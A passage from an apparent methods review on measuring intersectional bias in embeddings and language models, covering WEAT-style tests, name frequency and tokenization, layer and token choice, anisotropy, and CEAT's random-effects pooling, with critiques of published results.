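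Within each gender, nine of the ten models favoured upper-caste terms in English. The exception was mBART, which Sahoo and colleagues describe as favouring lower castes in both languages, although their Hindi scores for it favour upper castes (0.24 for men and 0.21 for women). They attribute the general pattern to training text that is more positive about upper castes. The word list may also explain it, because several of the lower-caste terms, including "bhangi" and "chuhda", are also common insults. A model could therefore place them near unpleasant words without having any wider stereotype about the people.

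For religion, Sahoo and colleagues tested names against career and family words and against non-violent and violent words. In Hindi, all eight models placed Hindu names closer than Muslim names to the non-violent words. They say the bias is usually against Muslims in all the models, but five of the ten models tested in English showed the opposite bias. Gender sometimes mattered much more than religion. In MuRIL's English scores, Muslim women's names were much closer to non-violent words than Hindu men's names (d of −1.14), while the difference between Hindu and Muslim women was only −0.01.

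The career test gives a better hint of an interaction. With IndicBERT in Hindi, men's names were more career-related than women's by an effect size of 0.97 among Muslims but only 0.11 among Hindus. These effect sizes have different denominators, so raw means would be needed to confirm the interaction. The paper also doesn't report how often each group's names occur, and taking the 14 most frequent names from each group doesn't make the groups equally frequent.

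Translating word lists causes a further problem. English lists of male and female words often include "he" and "she", but Hindi uses the same pronoun, "vah", for both. A Hindi list needs nouns such as the words for "man" and "woman", so it can't exactly copy the English list.

### Rare names and split names

Most current models divide text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common name such as Emily may be a single token, while Emilee becomes two, "Emi" and "lee". A researcher then has to combine the vectors for the pieces into one, and the result may depend on the method used.

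In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted 3,757 US first names in the training text of four models, or in reconstructions of it. Black women's names were both rare and usually split:

| Names of | Median count in Wikipedia | Share that are one token in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
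| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |

These counts could create a false interaction. White women's names are about a fifth as frequent as white men's. If the same ratio held among Black people, Black women's names would have a median count of about 4,600, but the actual median is only a third of that. If pleasantness rose steadily with the logarithm of frequency, Black women's names would score below the additive prediction even in a model with no racial or gender stereotypes. In all four bodies of text that Wolfe and Caliskan examined, Black women's names are 1.8 to 2.9 times rarer than the separate race and gender differences predict.

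A name's frequency does sometimes affect its association with pleasant words. In BERT, Wolfe and Caliskan found a correlation of 0.49 between the two for non-white names when they used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, but −0.02 when they used eight of each. In T5, another language model, the correlation was 0.02 with the longer lists and 0.23 with the shorter ones. Rarity can also weaken a stereotype. In BERT, the more common women's names were more closely associated with family than with career. A single correction for rarity therefore won't work for every model and word list.

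The "overfitting" in the paper's title refers to a claim that models rely too heavily on the few contexts in which they have seen a rare name. Part of the evidence for this claim no longer holds. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) corrected a coding error and then found no significant link between a name's frequency and how much the model changes its initial vector. The results on frequency, tokens and pleasantness don't depend on that measurement.

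Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, 2022) show how rare words can mislead a study of real attitudes. They adapted a Word2Vec model to tweets from each of 214 US metropolitan areas and ran the race test on each adapted model. Areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores also tended to have higher average IAT scores (correlation 0.23). But Black names were rarer in some areas than in others, and word embeddings tend to group rare words together. Since people use negative words less often than positive ones, rare names can sit closer to the unpleasant words.

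When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the relative frequency of Black names, none of the associations with their five measures of racial attitudes and segregation remained significant, and the association with IAT scores fell to 0.06. They conclude that name frequency explained all five associations. Their evidence is convincing for IAT scores but weaker for residential segregation, where the coefficient only changed from −0.19 to −0.12.

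Splitting a name into several tokens can matter separately from the name's frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with split names from the same race and gender group, matched on frequency and length, and measured which adjectives three models favoured for each name midway through their computation. When the name belonged to a fellowship applicant, the adjectives for single-token names were more favourable by 0.37 in Qwen3-4B, on a scale that weights adjectives from −5 to 5. The gap was 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B and practically zero in Ministral-3-3B. In a medical scenario, single-token names drew more worrying adjectives, so the effect isn't simply that these names get more favourable adjectives.

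However, tokenization doesn't fully explain the differences between racial groups' names. An and Rudinger tested 686 names in multiple-choice questions about social situations. BERT's pattern of errors differed between Black and white women's names even when all the names were single tokens. It also differed between one-token and three-token names of Black women.

Rare names can also make a null result hard to interpret. The Turkish study compared Turkish and Kurdish names on pleasantness and got p-values close to 1 in almost every test. It treated this as evidence of no difference, while noting that the Kurdish names might be too rare to test. If it used WEAT's usual one-sided test, though, p-values near 1 mean the Kurdish names came out as *more* pleasant. If there were no difference, the p-values would be scattered around 0.5.

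### Choosing the attribute words

Researchers use three kinds of attribute set, which answer different questions.

| Attribute words | Example | Can the scores rank groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared valence words | pleasant vs unpleasant | yes, on pleasantness |
| Shared domain words | career vs family | yes, on that trait |
| Each group's own stereotypes | "hair weaves" for African American women | no |

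Valence words give the broadest comparison but can miss differences in the content of stereotypes. Domain words are more specific, but each pair covers only one trait. Words taken from stereotypes about a particular group are the most sensitive to what people say about that group.

Two groups' scores can be compared only if both groups are scored on the same word sets. Suppose Black women get a d of 1.5 on a list of stereotypes about Black women, and Mexican American women get 1.2 on a list about Mexican American women. The difference could come from the groups or from the lists, since one list may contain more distinctive words, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. The same problem applies to the large effect sizes that Guo and Caliskan obtained with group-specific words. A study can use such words and still compare groups if it scores every group on every list.

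Word lists reused from an earlier test can still favor or penalize particular groups. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) reprints the lists from the 2017 race test. The pleasant words include "diploma", "diamond", "vacation" and "family", and the unpleasant words include "poverty", "jail", "sickness" and "cancer". In a test of class, "poor woman" would lie near "poverty" because of what the words mean. "Sickness" causes the same problem for disability. "Family" may slightly raise women's scores, since women's names are already closer to family words.

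The white name list also has more women's names than the Black name list (15 of 32, compared with 13 of 32). Women's names score as more pleasant in GloVe, so this difference probably adds a little to the measured race gap.

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, traced where researchers get such lists and found that researchers often reuse words developed for another context. They argue that researchers should document and evaluate their words before using them for sensitive measurements. Reuse is especially risky for composite groups because a list that works for race may include words that also define class, age or disability.

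### How short lists limit the p-value

Counting the observed grouping, the smallest p-value that the permutation test can give is one divided by the number of equal splits:

| Words per target set | Equal splits | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

With four words per set, no association can be significant at the 0.01 level, however strong it is. A two-sided test doubles the minimum p-value to 0.029, because swapping the two sets gives an equally extreme result. Wolfe and Caliskan follow a rule of at least eight words per set, which allows p-values well below 0.01 for a single test.

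Combining terms into phrases can make a sample look larger than it is. Four upper-caste and four lower-caste terms, each combined with four nouns for men, give 16 phrases per set and about 601 million ways to split them into two equal sets. A test that shuffles the phrases individually could return a p-value of around two in a billion. But the study still has only four terms for each caste group, and an odd association with one term affects four phrases. Shuffling the caste terms and keeping each term's phrases together gives only 70 splits and a minimum p-value of 0.014. Putting one name into several template sentences also makes the sample look larger than it is.

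### Checking a list before using it

The first check is whether the groups' names are similar in frequency and token count. Nayeem and Rafiei's matching rule offers a starting point. It gives each pair of names a mismatch score, where lower is better:

mismatch = |difference in log frequency| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

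With natural logarithms, names with 400 and 200 bearers differ by 0.69 on the first term. If their race shares are 90% and 80% and everything else matches, the total is 0.84. Nayeem and Rafiei matched names within each group. To compare names between groups, researchers would have to adapt the rule to use the share of each name's own majority group and require equal token counts. They should also take frequencies from the model's training text where possible, since voter rolls show how many people have a name, not how often anyone writes about them.

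Full balance may be impossible. Of the 879 Black women's names in Nayeem and Rafiei's stricter sample, only about 12 were single tokens in all 12 tokenizers they examined, compared with more than 200 white men's names. Matching also removes any disadvantage that comes from Black women's names being rare, so it tests only whether a model treats equally common names differently. Reporting both matched and unmatched results would show how much of the gap depends on rarity.

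The second check is to drop each word in turn and recompute the score. Suppose four names have association scores of 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and −0.11, and the comparison group has a mean of 0.05. The four names average 0.01, which looks like a disadvantage of 0.04. Without the last name, they average 0.05 and the gap disappears. The researcher should then find out whether that name is rare, has a second meaning or belongs to someone notorious. Attribute words should be checked in the same way.

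Finally, people who know the society should say what the words suggest to them. Voter records show which people have a given name, but readers may associate it with a different age or class. Sahoo and colleagues used three annotators to screen their list of Indian stereotypes and kept those that at least two recognised. A similar panel could guess the race, gender, age and class behind each name without seeing the intended answer. For phrases, the panel could flag insults and combinations that nobody would write.

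## Turning the words into vectors

A researcher can turn the chosen words into vectors in three main ways: look up a static vector for each word, compute one vector for a whole sentence containing the word, or take only the group word's vector from that sentence. The choice can reverse a result. In *Mind Your Bias*, Silke Husse and Andreas Spitz compared white men's and Black women's names in BERT, using traits from stereotypes about each group. The effect size was −0.53 with sentence vectors and 1.49 with the vectors of the names inside those sentences.

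### Static vectors and averaged phrases

I-WEAT works directly on static vectors for names, since GloVe has a vector for a name such as Latoya. GloVe has no vector for "Black woman", so researchers usually average the vectors for "Black" and "woman", which makes the result additive by construction.

Call the two words' vectors u and v, and rescale each to length 1. Their average points in the same direction as their sum, so its cosine with any attribute word a is

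cos(u + v, a) = [cos(u, a) + cos(v, a)] / |u + v|

Averaging this over each attribute set and subtracting gives the phrase's association score:

s(phrase) = [s(u) + s(v)] / |u + v|

The length |u + v| equals √(2 + 2 cos(u, v)), so it depends only on the angle between the two word vectors. If the words score 0.04 and 0.02 and have a cosine of 0.5, the length is √3, or about 1.73. The phrase then scores 0.06/1.73, or about 0.035.

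This formula doesn't depend on what people write about Black women in particular. If the vector for "weaves" were at right angles to those for "Black" and "woman", it would also be at right angles to their average, however often the training text connected hair weaves with Black women. A phrase vector made by averaging therefore can't reveal an emergent trait.

The interaction contrast is no more useful here. It is exactly zero if |u + v| is the same for all four race-by-gender phrases, and if the lengths differ, it can move away from zero for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. In the example, lowering the cosine between the two words from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the phrase's score from 0.035 to 0.037 without changing either word's own association.

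Averaging word vectors can make disadvantages seem to compound. Suppose "elderly", "rural" and "woman" each score −0.04 and every pair of their vectors has a cosine of 0.5. The average of two of them scores −0.046, and the average of all three scores −0.049. The score falls with each added word only because the length of the summed vector grows more slowly than the number of words.

*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022) proposes a different rule, in which the direction for a combined identity lies where the subspaces for race and gender intersect. Like a simple sum, this rule misses any association between the combined identity and a word whose vector is at right angles to both subspaces, because that vector is also at right angles to every direction inside them.

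A name avoids the problem because its vector comes from the contexts in which that name appears. If writers often mention hair weaves near names like Latoya and Keisha, the vectors for those names can move towards "weaves" even if the vectors for "Black" and "woman" do not. Another option is to train new vectors on text in which a single token, such as "black_woman", replaces the phrase "Black woman". This only works for phrases that people write often, which excludes most groups defined by three or more dimensions.

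### Sentence vectors

A contextual model computes the vector for "This is a Black woman" from the whole sentence rather than by averaging fixed word vectors, so the sentence's score may not be predictable from the scores of "Black" and "woman". This is the main advantage of I-SEAT for groups that have no single-word label.

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed SEAT's near-neutral templates, which produce sentences such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "There is love". Because words like "this" and "here" have little meaning of their own, the templates are meant to bring out the model's associations with the inserted word rather than with the contexts where it usually appears.

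The encoder then has to reduce each sentence to one vector, and May and colleagues used a different convention for each model. For GPT they took the vector of the last token, and for BERT the vector of a special marker that the model adds at the start of its input. For GloVe they averaged the word vectors, which uses the additive formula again and mixes in the template words. With sentences in place of bare names, GloVe's score on the race test fell from 1.41 to 0.52.

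One of their new tests targets the "angry Black woman" stereotype. It compares Black women's names with white women's names, using adjectives from a scholarly discussion of the stereotype and their opposites. These are the sentence-level effect sizes for six encoders, next to the flower-insect control:

| Encoder | Flowers vs insects (d) | Angry Black woman (d) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 1.56 | 0.62 |
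| InferSent | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| GenSen | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38 | −0.19 |
| GPT | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| BERT (large) | 0.62 | −0.17 |

All six control results are significant after correction for multiple tests, as are the first three results for the stereotype. May and colleagues warn against concluding that the other three encoders are free of the stereotype, because SEAT, like WEAT, can't show that a bias is absent. The test also includes no Black men, so a high score could reflect a stereotype about Black people in general. The scores alone can't show that the stereotype is intersectional, and May and colleagues base that description on earlier social research.

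May and colleagues also doubted that the encoders treat each set of sentences as one coherent concept. Tests of math against arts and of science against arts should give similar results, since both contrast technical subjects with the arts. But the math and science tests gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14 for BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 for GPT. They suggested that the templates may not be neutral to the encoder, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models.

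Sentence tests tended to produce more significant results than word tests but smaller effects. On the race test, the Universal Sentence Encoder's effect size was 0.52 with bare names, which was not significant, and 0.32 with sentences, which was significant at the 0.01 level. Because the sentences repeat the same names, the additional significant results are weak evidence.

The table leaves out ELMo, an early contextual model, because its scores came from faulty code. Husse and Spitz found that the program passed each sentence to ELMo as one string, so the model embedded individual letters instead of words. Fixing the error raised the career-family score from −0.38 to 1.38. Tan and Celis reused the code, so the same error affects their ELMo results, including those for Black women.

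### The group word inside its sentence

Tan and Celis proposed keeping the templates but using only the vector of the word of interest. For "This is Shanice", that is the vector for "Shanice" after the model has adjusted it for the surrounding words. They argued that a sentence vector also includes effects of the template, which can hide a bias.

Across six contextual models, they found 93 instances in which a test gave a significant result with at least one of the two kinds of vector:

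| Significant with | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the word's vector only | 34 | 36.6% |
| the sentence vector only | 24 | 25.8% |
| both | 35 | 37.6% |

Each kind of vector therefore missed many of the effects that the other detected. The counts don't show which is more accurate, since a significant result can still be wrong. Tan and Celis's control test is better evidence, and it strongly favoured word vectors. For the smaller version of BERT, the flower-insect score was −0.22 with sentence vectors and +1.00 with vectors for the word in context.

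However, the −0.22 did not replicate. Husse and Spitz got 0.93 with sentence vectors and 1.08 with word vectors. The original figure may be a mistake. Tan and Celis also report −0.25 for the larger BERT, where May and colleagues had found 0.62. For all six contextual models, Tan and Celis's sentence scores on this control are within 0.02 of their scores for bare words, and no other test in the same table shows such a match. The program may have run the bare words twice.

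Husse and Spitz still recommend word vectors, because sentence vectors gave fewer significant results and smaller effects overall. But in their results for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, word vectors failed the flower-insect control, with a non-significant score of 0.16, while sentence vectors scored 0.68.

Results in Italian are also mixed. Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2025), in *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models*, first tested an Italian GPT-2 on bare words and found that it linked men with rationality and women with emotion, and Indians with low-skilled work. When they tested sentences, they needed both kinds of vector to find these two biases again. An Italian BERT gave the opposite result for rationality and emotion, with a d of −1.22 against GPT-2's 1.20.

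### Choosing the token

A word that the tokenizer splits into pieces has one vector per piece. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a neuroscience study that needed a vector for every word in a story, gives the example of "corkscrew", which Llama-3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". The study used the last piece's vector. In models like GPT and Llama, each vector depends only on the text up to that point, so the vector for "c" contains no information about the rest of the word.

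Tan and Celis used the first piece's vector, even for GPT and GPT-2. If a tokenizer splits Latisha into "Lat" and "isha", their method gives it the same vector as any other name in the same template that starts with the token "Lat". This is less of a problem for BERT, which processes text in both directions, so the first piece's vector can reflect the later pieces.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, measured how much this choice matters in four open chat models. They scored words for pleasantness and correlated the scores with people's ratings:

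| Model | First piece | Average of pieces | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The choice matters more for composite groups because tokenizers split some groups' names much more often than others'. In the BERT test of white men's against Black women's names, Husse and Spitz got 1.49 by averaging the pieces, 1.36 with the first piece and 0.09 with the last. They conclude that the choice doesn't seem to affect the detected biases, which is hard to reconcile with these results. They also say that Tan and Celis used the last piece, but Tan and Celis's appendix specifies the first. A paper that reports only that it used "the word's vector" omits a detail that can determine its result.

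Word order matters in a GPT-type model because a word's vector reflects only that word and the words before it. In "Black woman", only the vector for "woman" reflects both words, so the last word is the safer choice for representing the phrase. Templates that begin with the name add nothing at the word level, because "Kate" has the same vector in "Kate is here" and "Kate is there".

Researchers who want a sentence vector must also choose how to pool the token vectors. Current embedding models, which developers train to represent whole texts as vectors, often come with a recommended pooling rule. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026), a study of 25 embedding models and six ordinary language models, used the recommended rule where one was available. A bias test that applies one rule to every model may compare some models on vectors their developers never intended to be used.

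### Choosing the layer

A contextual model computes its vectors in layers. The input layer reflects only which token is present, and each later layer mixes in more of the context. The last layers also prepare the model for its training task, such as predicting the next word. For this reason, the EEG study took its contextual vectors from layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1. Tan and Celis used the top layer of BERT, GPT and GPT-2.

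In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) tested every layer of five models. They measured how well the vectors' association with pleasant and unpleasant words matched people's ratings of 399 words. The first two columns of numbers use cosine similarity, and the last uses a projection method explained in the next part.

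| Model | Best layer, cosine | Top layer, cosine | Top layer, projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.82 (layer 12 of 24) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| T5 | 0.85 (layer 4 of 12) | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| ALBERT | 0.85 (layer 1 of 12) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| XLNet | 0.74 (input layer) | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 (layer 5 of 12) | 0.33 | 0.48 |

With cosine similarity, the top layer is worse than the best layer in every model. But the best layer for single words may be too early for composite groups. XLNet's input layer matches the ratings best, but it doesn't use context, so its vector for "woman" is the same in "rural woman" and "urban woman". Researchers need a layer that does well on single words and also combines the words of a phrase. They should use control tests to choose it before looking at any group's score, because trying every layer of a 24-layer model would give them 24 chances to find a striking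 result.

### When all the vectors point in similar directions

Cosine similarity performs badly in upper layers partly because the vectors there point in similar directions, a property called *anisotropy*. For example, suppose each word's vector has two components, one that all words share and one for pleasantness. A pleasant attribute word might be (10, 1) and an unpleasant one (10, −1). A target word at (10, 1) has cosines of 1.00 and 0.98 with them, so its association score is only 0.02. Without the shared component, the cosines would be 1 and −1.

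If the shared component were the same for every word, all the scores would shrink together and d would hardly change. It causes problems when it varies between words. A second target word at (2, 1) has the same pleasantness component as the first, but its cosines are 0.934 and 0.845, so its association score is 0.09, more than four times the first word's. If rare names had a smaller shared component than common ones, their rarity could look like a strong stereotype in a cosine test.

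One remedy is to remove the dominant directions or standardise each entry of the vectors before computing cosines. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues object that this discards information. They use a projection instead:

1. Compute the model's vectors for 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets with the widest possible margin.
3. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the *valence direction*, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant.
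4. Score any other vector by how far it extends along that direction.

In the example, the valence direction is the second axis, so both target words score 1 and the shared component has no effect. In every real model, projection does better than cosine similarity at the top layer, but RoBERTa's correlation is still only 0.48, so a valence test on its top layer would be weak with either method.

### Twelve dimensions in one sentence

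Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues used the projection to study sentences that combine many identities. They chose 12 dimensions, including age, weight, social class, race, religion, sexual orientation and sex, with two words for each. A typical sentence is "a young thin ... female person". All combinations give 2¹² = 4,096 sentences, and each identity word appears in 2,048 of them. They took the top-layer vector of the final word, "person", instead of the identity words' own vectors. By that word, even a GPT-type model has processed the rest of the sentence.

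The effect size for each dimension was the difference between the average valence of "person" after one word and its average after the other, divided by the standard deviation over all the sentences. Averaged over the five models, the largest effects were 0.60 for "cisgender" versus "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" versus "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" versus "homosexual". In GPT-Neo, "homosexual" appeared in more than 99% of the least pleasant tenth of the sentences, and "heterosexual" in more than 90% of the most pleasant tenth.

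These effect sizes can't be compared with those from ordinary tests. The relation between d and the overall variance in the first section implies that a dimension explains d²/4 of the variation, so an effect size of 0.60 corresponds to 9% of the variation in a model's valence scores. Since the design is balanced, the shares of the 12 dimensions can't add up to more than 100%, and their squared effect sizes can't add up to more than 4. If one dimension has a very large effect, the effects of the others must be smaller, even if their raw gaps are unchanged.

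The sentences are intersectional, but each effect size describes a single dimension, averaged over the other 11. The design would also let a researcher measure interactions between dimensions. The 12 dimensions form 66 pairs, and each pair divides the sentences into four groups of 1,024. A researcher could compute an interaction contrast for class and sex, for example, from the average valence of "person" in each of the four groups. Zhang and colleagues, who reused the design in 2026, list the restriction to single categories as the main limitation of their study.

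The test also uses few distinct words, despite its large number of sentences. It represents social class only with "affluent" and "destitute", and "destitute" is bleak whoever it describes. "Stupid" and "ignorant" raise the same problem for intelligence and education. "Cisgender" is about 20 times rarer than "transgender" in books. The effect of word order is untested too, because trying every order would have taken about two trillion sentences. Hardly anyone writes sentences with 12 identity words in a row, so the results may not carry over to ordinary descriptions of people.

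### Newer open models and commercial embeddings

Zhang and colleagues applied the 12-dimension test to the internal vectors, or *hidden states*, of the four chat models in the token comparison above, all small open models from 2024. They measured the valence of "person" before and after asking each model to check its understanding of the sentence for stereotypes. Averaged over three versions of the request, the variance of valence across sentences fell by 73% to 88%, depending on the model.

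The standardised gaps between categories improved much less. They shrank in only 53% of cases for Llama-3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5, and all four models had some gaps that grew. Variance can fall without these gaps shrinking, because an effect size doesn't change when every difference shrinks in proportion. The fall in variance also may not mean less bias, because the request adds text before "person", and in these models any earlier text can change the vector.

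Other recent studies test embedding models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran WEAT on two open models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, using 20 job postings written in stereotypically masculine language and 20 in stereotypically feminine language. The masculine postings were closer to male terms. The paper treats this as indirect support for its experiments on chat models, because those were different systems from the embedding models.

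Results for one model family may also not hold for another. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) applied WEAT to emoji with different skin tones. Some models associated lighter tones with the more positive words, while Gemma and Llama associated darker tones with those words. This test and the one on job postings each examine a single dimension of identity, so they provide little evidence about composite groups.

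Commercial embedding services return a vector for any text, which makes I-SEAT easy to run on them. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested nine models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Cohere and Amazon, and found that all associated certain professions with gendered terms. The size of the effect varied widely between models and could depend on the exact words used.

Names have an unusually strong influence on some of these vectors. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that models from Google and OpenAI could produce similar vectors for stories because they shared names, even when their plots differed. A short template like "Latoya is here" probably gives a clear signal about the name. In longer, more natural sentences, the name could outweigh the content the researcher wanted to test.

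Closed chat models don't expose their hidden states, so outside researchers can't run these tests on them directly. The vectors from OpenAI's embedding service don't come from the hidden states of the model behind ChatGPT. Arimanda and colleagues scored GPT-4o and Claude by applying a separate encoder to text the models had written, so the scores depend on both the text and the encoder.

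## Pooling over many sentences with CEAT

A contextual model gives the name Latoya a different vector in every sentence, so a test built on a few templates produces only a few of the possible scores. CEAT draws many sentences from real text. Guo and Caliskan used it to argue that stereotypes about Black and Mexican American women are the strongest of the biases they measured. Researchers still use the test, for example Arimanda and Muthiah in 2026.

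### Drawing one vector per word

The sentences come from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two target sets and two attribute sets, as in WEAT.
2. For each word, collect Reddit sentences that contain it and run them through the model.
3. Keep only the vector for the word itself. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2, this is the top-layer vector of the word's last token.
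4. Draw one vector at random for each word and compute d.
5. Repeat step 4 N times, normally 10,000.
6. Combine the N effect sizes into one score and one p-value.

Trying every combination of sentences is impractical. Even with four sets of five words and two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If a word appears in at least N sentences, CEAT uses a different vector for it in each of the N draws. For rarer words, it has to reuse vectors. If a name appeared in only 50 sentences, each of its vectors would be used about 200 times in 10,000 draws.

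The main advantage of CEAT is that the result doesn't depend on one researcher's templates. Guo and Caliskan describe the template scores of Tan and Celis as single samples from the distribution that CEAT estimates. The drawback is that the score reflects Reddit as well as the model. If Reddit users mention a name mostly in jokes, the jokes will affect its vectors. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that the comments reflect their writers' biases.

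### Combining the effect sizes

CEAT combines the draws with a *random-effects model*, a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials, and treats each draw of sentences as a trial. Two trials of the same drug can give different results because they happened to enrol different patients, or because the drug works differently in the two settings. The model estimates both kinds of variation.

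Let dᵢ be the effect size in draw i, and let Vᵢ be its *in-sample variance*, which should express how uncertain that one effect size is. Each draw first gets a provisional weight Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ. Two intermediate quantities follow:

Q = Σ Wᵢdᵢ² − (Σ Wᵢdᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ

c = Σ Wᵢ − Σ Wᵢ² / Σ Wᵢ

Q measures how much the effect sizes differ from one another. If they differed only because each is uncertain, Q would be about N − 1. The model attributes any excess to real differences between draws:

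between-sample variance = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or 0 if that is negative

The final weight of each draw, the combined effect size (CES) and its standard error (SE) are then

vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + between-sample variance)

CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

SE = √(1 / Σ vᵢ)

Finally, CEAT divides the CES by its standard error to get z, and reads a two-sided p-value from the normal distribution.

Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, each with an in-sample variance of 0.04. Then Q is 8, c is 50, and the between-sample variance is (8 − 2)/50 = 0.12. Each draw gets a weight of 1/0.16 = 6.25, so the CES is 0.6 and the standard error is 0.23.

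### The results for four models

Guo and Caliskan ran the ten tests from the 2017 WEAT paper and four new ones, which they call I1 to I4 (unrelated to Tan and Celis's tests with the same labels). Each new test compares 12 names of Black or Mexican American women with 12 names of white men. The attribute words describe stereotypes about the two groups, so a positive score means each group's names lie closer to its own stereotypes. The words come from a 2013 survey by the psychologists Ghavami and Peplau, which Guo and Caliskan also used to evaluate IBD and EIBD, their methods for finding such words automatically.

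| Test | Women compared with white men | Stereotypes about the women | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | Black | all | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| I2 | Black | emergent only | 1.25 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| I3 | Mexican American | all | 1.31 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| I4 | Mexican American | emergent only | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |

ELMo and BERT have large scores in the expected direction. GPT's are close to zero, and GPT-2's point in both directions.

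Guo and Caliskan's results for two of the four models contradict their conclusion that intersectional biases have the highest magnitude in every model. In BERT, the ordinary test of men's and women's names with career and family words scored 0.92, more than any of the four new tests. In GPT, all three gender tests (0.19, 0.24 and 0.26) scored higher than any of the new ones.

They also count significant results in the direction of the stereotype, which make up 13 of 16 results for the intersectional tests, 9 of 12 for gender and 8 of 12 for race. But when they rerun every test with the same fixed set of sentences for all four models, the counts are 12 of 16 for the intersectional tests and 10 of 12 for gender, so gender has the higher proportion.

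### The same groups with shared words

A bigger problem is that the race tests use pleasant and unpleasant words, whereas I1 uses words that people had already linked to Black women or to white men. Some of these words barely count as stereotypes, such as "darkskinned" on the Black women's list and "blond" on the white men's, so a model could score well on part of I1 by associating each group with its typical physical features.

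One fair comparison would have given the race test the same advantage. Ghavami and Peplau's survey also produced stereotype words for African Americans and European Americans in general. Guo and Caliskan print both lists but don't report a race test that uses them.

The other option is to score the composite groups on shared words. Guo and Caliskan do this in an appendix for every pair of six race-by-gender groups, using four pairs of attribute sets and 1,000 draws per test. The results for white men against Black women look very different from I1. A positive score in the last four rows means white men's names are closer to the first set of words.

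| Attribute words | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own stereotypes (I1) | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pleasant vs unpleasant | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Career vs family | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Math vs arts | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.14 | −0.62 |
| Science vs arts | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 | −0.19 |

In three of the four models, Black women's names are more strongly associated with pleasantness than white men's names. The main race test, which uses nearly the same words, gave 0.49, 0.44, −0.11 and −0.19. So in every model, white men have less of an advantage over Black women than white people have over Black people in general. If the intersectional bias were stronger than the racial bias, one would expect the opposite.

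The career scores are high, but they seem to be mostly about gender. The next table compares each of the other five groups with white men in the two models that have large scores.

| Group compared with white men | Pleasant, ELMo | Pleasant, BERT | Career, ELMo | Career, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.49 | −0.33 | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Black men | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Black women | −0.35 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
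| Mexican American men | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Mexican American women | −0.82 | −0.19 | 1.14 | 0.68 |

In ELMo, the three groups of women have almost the same career score, and comparing white with Black women directly gives only 0.04. On pleasantness, Black men score furthest below white men in ELMo, and both groups of minority men do in BERT.

BERT's career score for Black women (0.90) is the best evidence in these tables for an extra disadvantage. It is higher than white women's, and the direct comparison gives 0.22. But it is close to the sum of the scores for white women and Black men (0.73 + 0.16 = 0.89). Effect sizes don't strictly add up, so this is only a rough check, but it shows no sign of an interaction. The gap between Black and white women also disappears in the fixed-sentence version, where both score 0.40 against white men and the direct comparison gives 0.01.

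So the claim that intersectional biases are the strongest depends on the attribute words. I1 to I4 still show that ELMo and BERT place these women's names near words that people use to stereotype them.

### What the p-values measure

Nearly all the p-values in the main results are tiny, and most are below 10⁻³⁰. GPT-2's score of 0.02 on I2 is significant at the 0.01 level, though an effect that small is negligible.

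The number of draws explains this. When the draws have similar weights, the standard error is about S/√N, where S is the standard deviation of the N effect sizes. If S is 0.5, then:

- with 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.005, and a CES of 0.02 gives z = 4 and p = 0.00006;
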